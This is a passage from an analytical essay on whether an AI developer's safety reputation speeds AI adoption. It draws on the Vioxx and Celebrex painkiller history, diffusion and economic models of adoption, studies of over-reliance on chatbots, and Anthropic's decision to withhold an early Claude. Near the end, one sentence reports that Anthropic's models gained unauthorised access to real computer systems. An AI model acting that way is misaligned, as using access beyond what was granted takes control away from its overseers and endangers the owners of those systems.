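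Anthropic discusses some of these harms in its prospectus. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, compares the filing with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. The prospectus covers job displacement, rogue agents and the concentration of the industry, but as risks to Anthropic. It mentions over-reliance once and never mentions deskilling, the loss of human skill. The register includes a doctor in Poland whose skills declined through over-reliance on an algorithm. A prospectus is meant to warn shareholders, so these omissions are weak evidence of what Anthropic worries about. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a second document on the harms to everyone else.

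### Arguments that safety speeds deployment

Some of the people who most want AI to be safe have worried that safety work itself brings dangerous systems into use. The writer Nathan Barnard distinguishes what an AI system can do from how useful it is to people. Safety research makes a system more useful, even though it may not expand what the system can do. For example, nobody would buy a cleaning robot that occasionally killed a baby, so research that prevented those deaths would also create a market for the robot.

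Barnard's main concern is that a company deciding whether to release a very powerful system would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company will accept any risk below 5 per cent, that society should accept no more than 0.1 per cent, and that safety research cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 4. The research would then lead the company to release a system with a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which it would otherwise have held back.

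He would continue the research while the answer is uncertain, because it is easier to stop a research programme than to start one. If the company would have released the system anyway, the research cuts the risk by more than half. Companies might also have done the same research themselves, in which case outsiders who do it change very little.

Barnard was writing about research, but his argument is more worrying when applied to reputation, because a company and its customers act on the risk they perceive. If research lowers the risk from 10 per cent to 4 and the company then releases the technology, the real risk has at least fallen by six percentage points. If a good reputation lowers only the perceived risk by that amount, it leads to the same release with the real risk still at 10 per cent.

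The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that whether a technical advance in safety helps depends on who uses it. An obedient model will help someone build a dangerous one, and tools for understanding a model's inner workings also help its developers improve it faster. He thinks advances in safety almost always speed up AI development, because companies immediately use better control over their models to ship products. But he doesn't oppose all acceleration, and was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly because it helped the public come to terms with what was happening.

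The AI research company AE Studio accepts much of this reasoning but sees it as good news. *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* points out that the leading developers all adopted training from human feedback, which began as an alignment technique, because their products could not compete without it. If safer models are also better products, companies will invest in safety even if they have no concern for humanity. One reader objected that this would be good news only if the arrival date of very powerful AI were fixed. Research that makes models more useful may bring that date forward.

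Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, comes closer to an argument about reputation. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes improving the balance between safety and general capabilities. But Hendrycks has acknowledged that even research that improves only safety could hasten a catastrophe, because companies are more likely to deploy systems that people view as safe. He considers this effect very small compared with that of working directly on capabilities. He also thinks the objection is too broad, because it would apply to any public discussion of AI's dangers, which may attract investment to AI.

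Paul Christiano, who did early work on training from human feedback, roughly guesses that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety without trying to avoid advancing capabilities, they might speed up overall progress by less than 1 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for an extra tenth working on capabilities. He was more critical of laboratories that deliberately generate hype, and he praised Anthropic for using an early chatbot for research without publicising it.

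Both replies are about how fast researchers develop AI. Even if they are correct, a developer's reputation for safety could have a large effect on adoption. It might do almost nothing to make AI more capable, but still determine whether a bank's risk committee approves an AI agent.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2023 that society would refuse to let a company deploy superhuman AI without broad agreement that it was safe, so the ability to align such systems could become the main limit on their use. He meant this as a reason to invest in alignment, even for people who cared only about beating China. But if he is right, public distrust slows the deployment of AI, and anything that builds trust will speed it up, whether the trust comes from a real solution or from a reputation for safety.

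Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) acknowledges that people might adjust their use of AI to how safe it is, and notes that self-driving cars will probably be quite safe by the time they are common. But Carlsmith mainly worries that people will deploy misaligned systems anyway, because these are much easier to build than aligned ones. So far, safety concerns seem to limit adoption less than Aschenbrenner expected. Large banks buy Anthropic's models despite the company's own warnings about existential risk, though these models are not yet the superhuman systems Aschenbrenner had in mind.

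### The painkillers that were gentler on the stomach

A well-documented case from medicine shows how a safer product can increase the harm it was meant to reduce. Ibuprofen and similar anti-inflammatory drugs block two enzymes: COX-2, which triggers inflammation, and COX-1, which helps protect the stomach. According to *Direct Oral Anticoagulants, COX-2–Selective NSAIDs, and Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Atrial Fibrillation*, these drugs can quadruple the risk of bleeding in the stomach and gut. In 1999 drug companies launched Celebrex (celecoxib) and Vioxx (rofecoxib), which mainly block COX-2. In trials, drugs of this type carried up to 60 per cent less risk of bleeding than the older ones.

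The new drugs relieved pain no better than the old ones and cost 10 to 15 times as much, according to UChicago Medicine's *Study shows drugs such as Vioxx and Celebrex were widely over-used* (2005). Treatment guidelines therefore recommended the older drugs for patients at low or very low risk of stomach trouble. Such patients made up 73 per cent of those that researchers in Chicago and Stanford studied, while only 2 per cent were at high enough risk for the guidelines to recommend a new drug.

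Doctors did not follow the guidelines closely. *National Trends in Cyclooxygenase-2 Inhibitor Use Since Market Release* (Dai, Stafford and Alexander, 2005) used national surveys of visits to American doctors. Among visits that led to a prescription for either type of drug, the new type's share rose from 35 per cent in 1999 to 61 per cent in 2001. Among patients at the lowest risk, it rose from 12 per cent in 1999 to 35 per cent in 2002. Patients who could have used an older drug accounted for more than 63 per cent of the growth. Advertising helped increase use of the new drugs. In 2000, Vioxx was the most aggressively promoted drug in the country, with $161 million spent on advertising to the public alone.

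Those figures show that the new drugs reached people who did not need them, but not that more people were taking painkillers. *Accounting for the increase in NSAID expenditure* (Barton, Avery and Whynes, 2006) examined whether the market had expanded in England. By the third quarter of 2004, doctors were writing 1.23 million prescriptions a quarter for Celebrex and Vioxx, while quarterly prescriptions for three older drugs had fallen by only 0.46 million since early 1999. If doctors would otherwise have kept prescribing the older drugs at the original rate, the diversion share, d, was about 0.37. Although the researchers counted prescriptions rather than patients, they suspected that the new drugs had "leaked" to patients whose doctors had previously thought the risk to the stomach too great.

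In Ontario, almost all of the growth in the use of COX-2 inhibitors came from more people taking anti-inflammatory drugs, rather than from patients switching from older ones. Mamdani, Juurlink and colleagues (2004), in *Gastrointestinal bleeding after the introduction of COX 2 inhibitors*, studied more than 1.3 million residents aged 66 and over. The share taking any anti-inflammatory drug rose from 14.0 to 19.8 per cent after the province's drug plan began to cover COX-2 inhibitors in 2000, and the new drugs accounted for the entire increase. Hospital admissions for bleeding in the upper gut had been falling but then rose by 10 per cent, which the researchers estimated at more than 650 extra admissions a year. They could not say whether better pain relief across the population made up for the additional bleeding.

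British Columbia's plan paid for the new drugs only if a doctor obtained special permission. On a slightly different measure, anti-inflammatory use among older people rose by 25 per cent in British Columbia and 51 per cent in Ontario. Hospital admissions for bleeding rose significantly only in Ontario. This makes it more likely that the drugs caused the extra bleeding, although the provinces may have differed in other ways.

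Whether a drug with a lower bleeding risk increases total bleeding depends on d, the share of its users who switched from an older drug. Suppose the risk is 1 for someone who takes nothing, 4 for someone on an older drug, and 1.6 for someone on a new drug, which is 60 per cent below 4. Each patient who switches reduces the total by 2.4, and each new patient increases it by 0.6. Total bleeding therefore rises only if more than four people start taking the drug for every one who switches, which means that d is below 0.2. On these figures, the new drugs should have reduced bleeding in England and increased it in Ontario.

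Based on the same figures, however, admissions in Ontario should have risen by only about 2.5 per cent, a quarter of the actual increase. If the new drugs had been as hard on the stomach as the old ones, the expected rise would have been about 12 per cent. The new drugs may have harmed the stomach more in ordinary practice than in trials, and MDedge's *COX-2 Inhibitors Found No Safer Than NSAIDs for GI* reports a large British observational study with that result. Or the new patients may have been frailer than average. Ontario's plan covered the new drugs only for people who had stomach disease or had done badly on several older drugs, and such people may bleed more whatever they take.

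Vioxx also turned out to be dangerous to the heart. In a large trial published in 2000, patients taking a high dose had five times as many heart attacks as patients taking naproxen, an older drug, though some researchers thought naproxen might be protecting the heart. In a later trial, 2,586 people took either a standard dose or a placebo. The Vioxx group had 45 cardiovascular events and the placebo group had 25, and Merck, the manufacturer, withdrew the drug in September 2004.

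Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration and the health provider Kaiser Permanente estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, many of them fatal. They based the estimate on the 106.7 million prescriptions, the normal rate of heart attacks, and the increases in risk in Merck's own trials, which were fivefold at high doses and twofold at standard doses. In the records of Californian patients, they found smaller increases, threefold at high doses and 1.23-fold at standard doses, and the increase at standard doses was not statistically significant. Using the Californian figures instead would cut the estimate by about two-thirds.

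Studies of hospital records differ on whether Vioxx raised heart-attack rates in whole populations. Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007), in *The Tell-Tale Heart*, found that the rate of heart-attack admissions at two Boston hospitals was 18.5 per cent higher while Vioxx was on sale, and that the excess disappeared within a month of its withdrawal. Mamdani and colleagues found no unusual rise in Ontario, but their data ended in February 2002. The trials leave little doubt that Vioxx harmed some patients' hearts, but the number of patients harmed is very uncertain.

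### How far AI resembles the painkillers

The painkillers' reputation for avoiding one kind of harm was not evidence that they avoided the other. AI buyers could make the same mistake if they took a developer's care with data as evidence that its agents make good decisions about patients. Judging a product only against its rivals can also mislead buyers. A new painkiller might well be better for the stomach than an older one, but it was worse than taking nothing for someone who would otherwise have gone without. Likewise, the safest available agent may still add risk at a bank that would otherwise not use one.

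The comparison is weaker on scale risk. Bleeding and heart attacks are both per-use risks, since a million other people taking Vioxx did not increase the danger to any one patient's heart. The drugs also did not replace anybody's job or give Merck control over how hospitals worked. The Ontario study therefore shows how N × h can rise when h falls, but it provides no evidence about S(N). If AI's scale risks are large, total harm could rise even when d is high enough to reduce total per-use harm.

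The two cases also differ in who is harmed. Patients who took Vioxx ran the risk and received pain relief in return, while a worker may be harmed by an AI agent that their employer chose. The reputation for safety also belonged mainly to a type of drug, which companies promoted heavily, so the case doesn't show how much a manufacturer's reputation alone can speed adoption.

Mistakes with AI could be easier or harder to correct than mistakes with a drug. A developer can retrain a model or add a safeguard within weeks, whereas Merck could not make Vioxx safer for the heart. But Merck could stop selling Vioxx and patients could return to ibuprofen, while a company may be unable to stop using AI if it has dismissed the people who used to do the work.

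### Whether people check a trusted system less

A doctor who believed the new painkillers were safe had less reason to ask whether a patient needed one. Similarly, people may check an AI system less carefully if they trust its developer. Suppose a model gives wrong answers 10 per cent of the time and its users catch half of them, so 5 per cent of its answers do damage. A better model is wrong only 6 per cent of the time. If its users catch a quarter of the wrong answers, 4.5 per cent of its answers do damage, slightly fewer than before. If they catch only a tenth, 5.4 per cent do damage, and the more accurate model does more harm.

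*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people learn whether to rely on a chatbot. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for, so that in the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group.

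Participants learned to tell helpful assistants from unhelpful ones only when the researchers showed them the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, they followed helpful assistants 67 per cent of the time and unhelpful ones 21 per cent. Without it, they followed an always-wrong assistant 48 per cent of the time and an always-right one 38 per cent. Their reliance was high from the start and fell only after they saw evidence of mistakes. They did not need a famous name to trust a chatbot, so a developer's reputation may add less to over-reliance than expected.

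A good record had more effect. In a later experiment with feedback, people followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human ones 65 per cent, and a helpful record benefited the AI advisers more. In the first experiment, some assistants that had been right four times then argued for a wrong answer. They moved the students' confidence towards it by 46 points on average, compared with 23 points for assistants that had been right only half the time. The groups had 24 and 21 students, so the difference is uncertain. If it is real, customers of a developer that has earned its reputation will be less prepared for a rare mistake because they have seen its model succeed.

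None of these experiments varied the developer's name. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people notice and act on an AI system's mistakes. It says that a branded interface may make it harder to judge how far to rely on an answer, but that few researchers have studied this. Most of the studies measured whether people relied on an answer, and few measured whether they doubted or checked it, though someone can doubt an answer and still use it, or check it and miss the error.

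The link between trust and checking is also in dispute. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) treats trust as a predictor of over-reliance and cites an experiment in which people answering medical questions checked facts significantly less, and did worse, when they had access to AI. But *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) suggests that checking a chatbot may be a routine habit that has little to do with trust, because looking up a fact often takes only seconds. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, warnings lowered people's trust in a flattering chatbot but hardly changed its influence. This also suggests that more trust may not make people much more careless.

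Quick checks will not help much with an agent that ranks money-laundering cases, because the bank's staff cannot look up the right answer. They are like the participants who never received feedback. The bank could get feedback by having investigators work through a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's ranking, but this would take some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

A developer could also use its reputation to encourage users to check its systems' output. General warnings that AI makes mistakes have weak and mixed effects, but Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which telling people where a system tended to fail helped them catch its errors in three kinds of task. Customers have a legal reason to take such information seriously. A tribunal held Air Canada responsible when its chatbot misled a passenger, although the airline argued that the chatbot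 was a separate entity.

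## Why the speed of adoption matters

Doubling p in the Bass model brought the halfway point of adoption forward by almost two years, but nearly every eventual user had adopted by the fifteenth year either way. The fifth premise is that a trusted developer does harm even if it only causes the same hospitals and banks to start using AI agents sooner. This isn't obvious, but an earlier start might leave people worse off because some harms are discovered only after a delay, institutions and workers need time to adjust, or some adoption is hard to reverse.

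### A harm that takes three years to find

Suppose that agents for ranking money-laundering cases have a flaw that nobody notices for three years. By then, about 15 per cent of eventual users have an agent on the slower curve (p = 0.03, q = 0.38), compared with about 27 per cent on the faster curve (p = 0.06). Even if every bank stops using the agents as soon as the flaw is found, 12 more banks in every 100 have used one on the faster curve. Banks on that curve have also used their agents for longer on average. For every 100 eventual users, flawed use totals 36 years on the faster curve and 19 on the slower one.

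The gap depends on how long the flaw stays hidden. It is about three points if the flaw is discovered after one year, 19 points after five years, and almost zero after 15. Speed therefore matters most for harms that are discovered while a technology is still spreading. Vioxx was on sale for about five years before Merck withdrew it, and by then doctors had written more than 100 million prescriptions.

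Harm from AI could stay hidden for a long time if the people it affects don't know that anyone used AI. *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that nearly half of American adults don't know whether AI has played a part in their care. A patient who doesn't know is unlikely to blame AI for a bad decision.

This example assumes that the flaw takes three years to find however many banks use the agents. Suppose instead that it is found after a fixed amount of use, equal to the 19 years of use per 100 users that accumulate on the slower curve in those three years. The faster curve reaches that total after about 2.3 years. At discovery, 19 per cent of users have adopted the agents, compared with 15 per cent on the slower curve. But the total amount of flawed use is the same and everyone learns of the flaw about nine months sooner, so most of the extra harm disappears.

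### Time to adjust

Suppose a legislature needs five years to write and enforce rules for AI agents. By then, a third of eventual users would have adopted them on the slower curve and more than half on the faster one. Faster adoption also gives workers less time to adjust. New adoption peaks at about 11 users per 100 a year on the slower curve, shortly after the sixth year, and at about 13 on the faster curve, shortly after the fourth. On the faster curve, a retraining programme would have two years less to prepare for the peak and slightly more people to help when it came.

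Health care already shows signs of this strain. *KLAS Arch Collaborative 2026 Report* (Pennic, 2026) describes research on AI tools in electronic health records from the company Epic. The tools made clinicians more efficient, but three-quarters of the clinicians had no guidance on using AI. *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren’t sold* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that senior doctors and nurses at major health systems think investment in AI is increasingly outpacing strategic discipline.

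Delay helps only if people use the time to prepare. A hospital that puts off AI for two years without training anyone will be no better prepared afterwards. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and executives called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, so that laboratories and outside experts could agree on shared safety protocols. A guest article in Business & Finance says no discernible pause followed.

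Some adjustment also happens only in response to adoption. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe how factories adopted electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little for productivity. The gains came once factory owners rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers, which they learned to do by experimenting. If they had put off using electricity until they knew how to use it well, they might have waited much longer.

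### Adoption that is hard to undo

A bank that dismisses its investigators after buying an AI agent cannot easily go back to working without the agent. Similarly, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) suggest in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that once secondary schools use language models, it may be impossible to remove them even if it becomes clear that they harm learning.

In the Bass example, the harm from faster adoption depends heavily on whether users can stop. On the faster curve, the average eventual user adopts about 1.6 years sooner. If the agents are safe, this adds 164 years of use per 100 users. If the agents are harmful and everyone stops after three years, it adds 17 years of harmful use per 100 users. With a 10 per cent chance of harm, the faster curve is still better on average unless a year of harmful use does at least 87 times as much damage, on balance, as a year of safe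 use does good.

Now suppose that nobody who has adopted an agent can give it up for another 20 years. The 12 extra users on the faster curve then add more than 240 years of harmful use, and the threshold falls from 87 times to about six. These calculations leave out scale risk, which would lower both thresholds, but they suggest that modestly faster adoption does little damage when people can easily stop using the agent.

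### When evidence comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman, economists at MIT, ask how quickly society should adopt a technology that is better than the old one but could cause a disaster. In their model, the economy has many sectors, and each can switch to the new technology at any time. Nobody knows whether a disaster, such as widespread misuse, will ever happen. If it does, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

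In the model, μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is. Each year without a disaster is weak evidence that none is coming, so μ falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ). In the example, μ starts at 20 per cent and λ is 0.05, so a disaster that is coming would take 20 years to arrive on average. If none has happened, μ falls to about 13 per cent after ten years and 8 per cent after 20.

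When the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should switch once

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(r − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(r − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. The right side is the expected loss. μλ is the current yearly risk of disaster, and η is the chance that the sector could not then switch back. The bracket is the loss from then on if the sector is stuck, which consists of the old technology's output plus any damage beyond what the new technology produces. δ is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the two technologies, and r is the discount rate.

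Acemoglu and Lensman calculate how long different sectors should wait before adopting a new technology that people could misuse. In one example, the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, and misuse does five times as much damage in the most harmful sectors as in the least harmful. Even the least harmful sectors should then wait about 18 years, and full adoption should take about 40. If the new technology improves by 3.8 per cent a year instead, the least harmful sectors should start after about nine years, but the most harmful should wait almost 60. Faster progress is a reason for more caution in the most harmful sectors because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when misused.

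Companies left to themselves will adopt the technology too soon, because they bear only part of the damage. In one of the paper's illustrations, a company counts only the square root of the damage (δ), so a sector that would do damage of 5 acts as if it would do 2.2. That sector would adopt the slower-growing technology after about 30 years, when it should wait a little over 40.

The model has no trusted suppliers, but a safety reputation could enter it by lowering μ, the buyers' estimate of the chance of disaster. If that estimate fell from 20 to 10 per cent, the least harmful sectors would switch after about 12 years instead of 18. That would be the right decision if the developer's safety work had halved the danger, but about six years too soon if only the buyers' opinion had changed.

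In this model, waiting makes sense only because sectors might be unable to switch back after adopting the new technology. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero and each should adopt as soon as the new technology was better. The model doesn't include the risk of discovering a disaster late, because everybody notices it the moment it happens. The 40 years should not be read as a forecast, because the starting value of 20 per cent is double the median answer about existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and the paper stresses how uncertain all these values are.

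The most disputed assumption is that people learn about the danger over time, no matter how little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But they accept that early use might teach people more or raise the risk, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation could prevent misuse.

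### When evidence comes from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that assumption and reaches a different conclusion. The model has two periods. Each unit of AI use brings a benefit b and, if AI turns out to be harmful, a loss c that exceeds b. The probability of harm is again μ. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out by the end of the first period equals the share of possible users who have adopted it, so wider adoption makes discovery more likely.

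Without any prospect of learning, society should adopt AI only if μ is below b/c. If people learn from use and can stop afterwards, full adoption is worth trying as long as its expected value is positive:

b − μc + β(1 − μ)b > 0

β is the weight given to the second period. The first two terms are the expected result of the first period, and the last is the benefit of continuing if AI proves safe. Rearranging gives a higher limit on μ:

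μ < (1 + β)b/(c + βb)

Suppose that the benefit b is 1, the harm c is 3 and the discount factor β is 0.9. If society can't learn from using AI, it should reject AI when the chance of harm is above 33 per cent. If it can learn, it should accept a chance of up to 49 per cent. At 35 per cent, it expects to lose 0.05 per user in the first period, but it has a 65 per cent chance of discovering that AI is safe and gaining 1 per user in the second.

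The table uses these values to show what percentage of possible users should ideally adopt AI in the first period under each combination of assumptions. In the cases where people learn by waiting, laboratory research has a 50% chance of detecting a harm.

| How people learn | Can users stop? | Chance of harm 30% | Chance of harm 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| They learn nothing | Yes or no | 100 | 0 |
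| By waiting | Yes | 100 | 0 |
| By waiting | No | 0 | 0 |
| By using AI | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| By using AI | No | 59 | 46 |

An irreversible technology is worth delaying altogether if research can reveal its dangers in the meantime, a conclusion close to Acemoglu and Lensman's. If the dangers can be discovered only through use, the best policy is partial adoption, at a pace slower than an optimist would otherwise choose and faster than a pessimist would.

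Gans thinks learning from use is a good way to assess many of the harms people worry about. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without deployment. They depend on how millions of people respond, which a laboratory cannot reproduce. For example, a test might show that a chatbot can write a student's essay, but not whether schools will find better ways to teach. Gans accepts that testing before release works well for drugs and buildings, which behave in tests much as they do afterwards.

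His argument is weaker where use reveals little. A bank that never checks the cases its agent ranked low could use the agent for years without learning whether it works, and signing up 1,000 more banks would not help. The argument also justifies only as much use as learning requires. If 50 well-studied hospitals could expose a fault, the need to learn is no reason for 5,000 to adopt the system. Some dangers, such as a model's ability to help terrorists build a biological weapon, are too severe to discover through use.

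In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning. In their model, people learn about an irreversible technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass, and some side effects may appear only with enough of both. They recommend that a regulator cap how far a company can scale up the technology in each period, and raise the cap as reassuring evidence arrives. They prove that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how much it stands to gain. The cap restrains the company only when it would otherwise go too far. A company stays below the cap because it has seen bad news or is allowing for the possibility of it, and its caution protects everyone else too.

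They do not say where the limit should be. They also think that, in hindsight, the 2023 call for a pause was premature, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

Together, the models support the fifth premise much better for some uses of AI than for others. A chatbot that drafts letters is easy to give up and its faults show quickly, so there is little reason to slow its adoption. An agent that replaces a bank's investigators is hard to remove, and its errors are hard to see. A developer's reputation for safety probably also speeds adoption most for agents of this kind.

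### The case for starting early

Delay also harms people, although they are harder to identify. If a careful developer's agent would help a hospital catch illnesses sooner, patients who fall ill before the hospital adopts it lose that benefit for good. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to protecting the status quo as a goal in itself. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. If a city keeps out a safer car for three years, it accepts extra crashes, as it would by allowing a dangerous one.

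AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would rather ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe than treat that delay as the end of the discussion, as many people do. If institutions can improve quickly, the time they need to adjust is not fixed, and pressure from early adopters may help make them change.

Use can also reveal faults that developers' own tests miss. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, often because the doctor suspected sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing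 chatbot, behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers hadn't expected people to have.

The sepsis tool supports both sides of the argument. Hospitals exposed a fault that tests on old records might never have revealed, but they did so by using the tool on sick people. A trial in a few hospitals, with staff comparing the tool's alerts with what happened to each patient, could have found the same fault while putting fewer patients at risk. Hospitals would still have learned from use, but adoption would have been slower and closer to Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit.

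Defenders have a more urgent reason to adopt AI quickly. Criminals can use AI agents without waiting for a risk committee's approval, so a bank that waits two years for a supplier it trusts may spend those years defending itself by hand against automated attacks. A careful developer that brings capable tools to the bank sooner could reduce the total harm from AI, even if all of the bank's use is new. Similarly, Gans lists cyber-security and tools against misinformation among the investments that would limit the damage if AI proves harmful.

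Security teams have a good reason to adopt AI early, but it doesn't apply to every other department. An agent that looks for weaknesses in a bank's software helps defend the bank, while an agent with access to customers' accounts gives attackers something new to hijack. A developer's general reputation for safety may speed up adoption of both.

### How fast high-stakes fields are moving

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society already strongly limits how fast AI is adopted where mistakes matter most. They examined about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used the technology behind modern language models. A major reason is safety, since it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every situation. Regulators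 such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which supervises medical devices, enforce some of the limits.

They also warn against confusing access with use. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most of them used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If they are right, even a highly trusted developer can shorten a hospital's delay only a little, because the hospital still has to satisfy regulators and retrain its staff.

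Evidence from 2026 suggests that medicine is adopting AI faster than this account implies, at least for some tasks. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), more than 80 per cent of physicians said they used AI professionally, twice the share in 2023, and the average number of uses had risen from 1.1 to 2.3. Physicians used AI mostly for documentation and summaries, but nearly 40 per cent relied on it to summarise research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points since 2024. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a later survey in which many physicians used AI to help make clinical decisions, despite worries about its accuracy and its effect on newer employees.

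Whole organisations are moving more slowly. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts Census Bureau figures showing that the share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose from 18.1 per cent in November 2025 to 27.6 per cent in early October 2026. The share of all businesses using AI rose from 17.3 to 24.6 per cent. The Bureau reworded its question during that time, which may explain part of both increases. Still, health care is not obviously lagging behind the rest of the economy.

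Bruce (2026), in *The AI tools health systems still won’t deploy*, reports that technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other health systems still rule out certain uses. So Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that adoption is slow for the most consequential decisions, even if AI spreads quickly through the work around them. But the boundary between the two is not firm, because summarising research sounds like office work and yet can change which treatment a doctor chooses.

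The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields but accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of using the point to play down AI's impact. Narayanan has since written in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) that his and Kapoor's view holds unless there is some break with the past, such as AI systems beginning to improve themselves.

If safety concerns slow the adoption of AI in hospitals, anything that settles those concerns will speed it up. In the American Medical Association's survey, 88 per cent of physicians said that validation of safety and effectiveness would be important in getting them to adopt AI, and 86 per cent said the same of data privacy assurances. A developer can validate safety and effectiveness through clinical trials, but these take time and may reveal faults. Relying on the developer's good reputation is quicker,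 but a hospital that does this instead of requiring a trial loses a chance to find faults before they affect its patients.

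## Whether rivals would have supplied it anyway

A hospital that relies on a developer's reputation for safety can start using AI before anyone has run a trial. But if another company was about to sell the hospital an equally acceptable system, the reputation hardly changes when the hospital starts. The sixth premise is therefore that a developer speeds diffusion only to the extent that others would not have supplied a similar capability to the same buyers at the same time.

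One way to measure this is to count the months by which a developer brings wide use forward, where wide use means that half of a given group of buyers have adopted. The advance, A, has two parts:

A = L + (W − w)

L is how much later a rival would have offered something comparable. W is how long buyers would have taken to accept the rival's version, and w is how long they take to accept the trusted developer's. Suppose a rival's agent for money-laundering cases comes out four months after the trusted developer's, and a typical bank needs 15 months to approve the rival's agent but only six to approve the trusted one. Wide use comes 13 months sooner (4 + 15 − 6) than it would have with the rival's agent alone. Reputation accounts for nine of those months, and the other four come from the trusted developer finishing first. If the rival's agent had come out three months before the trusted developer's,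 L would be −3 and wide use would come six months sooner.

Speeding up adoption by a few months has a limited effect. In the Bass model, with the starting values used earlier, shifting the whole curve six months earlier raises the number of adopters on any date by at most about six in every 100 eventual users.

Release dates give only a rough idea of L, because companies react to one another. The gap between two releases understates L if the rival rushed out its product in response to the trusted developer, as OpenAI seems to have done with ChatGPT. The gap can overstate L if the rival stayed away because the trusted developer had already won the customer, which may have happened with Anthropic's rivals and the Pentagon's classified systems.

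### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for Time magazine, Anthropic decided to keep the first version of Claude for safety research in the summer of 2022, about three months before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic had roughly 50 employees, and a release could have made it rich and famous. Dario Amodei held Claude back because he feared starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He now describes the decision as "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

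The race began anyway. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Claude followed in March 2023, according to NDTV.

Anthropic's unreleased chatbot may have hastened ChatGPT's release. Reuters reported in June 2026 (in an article republished by Inside Retail) that OpenAI heard rumours of Anthropic's project in mid-November 2022, and that Sam Altman then told his staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. "We got to ship this in two weeks," one person recalled. OpenAI was already working on similar products, and its officials had at one point considered launching an assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. The table shows what might have happened if either company had acted differently.

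| Course of events | First widely used chatbot |
|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude soon after training it | Summer 2022 |
| Anthropic holds Claude back, but OpenAI hears about it (what happened) | 30 November 2022 |
| OpenAI hears no rumours and launches with GPT-4 | March 2023 |

Holding Claude back delayed the spread of chatbots by about three months compared with releasing it that summer. Anthropic still brought that spread forward by about three and a half months compared with never having built Claude. Critics and defenders of the company can therefore both cite the episode, depending on whether they are judging the decision to build Claude or to withhold it.

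Neither figure is certain. OpenAI had only considered the March date, and it might have launched earlier or later for other reasons. John Schulman, a co-founder, was separately working on a chat interface that could have become a product at any time. The account of the rumours also relies on sources Reuters did not name. And Claude might not have become popular in the summer of 2022, since a small, unknown start-up would have struggled to serve millions of users.

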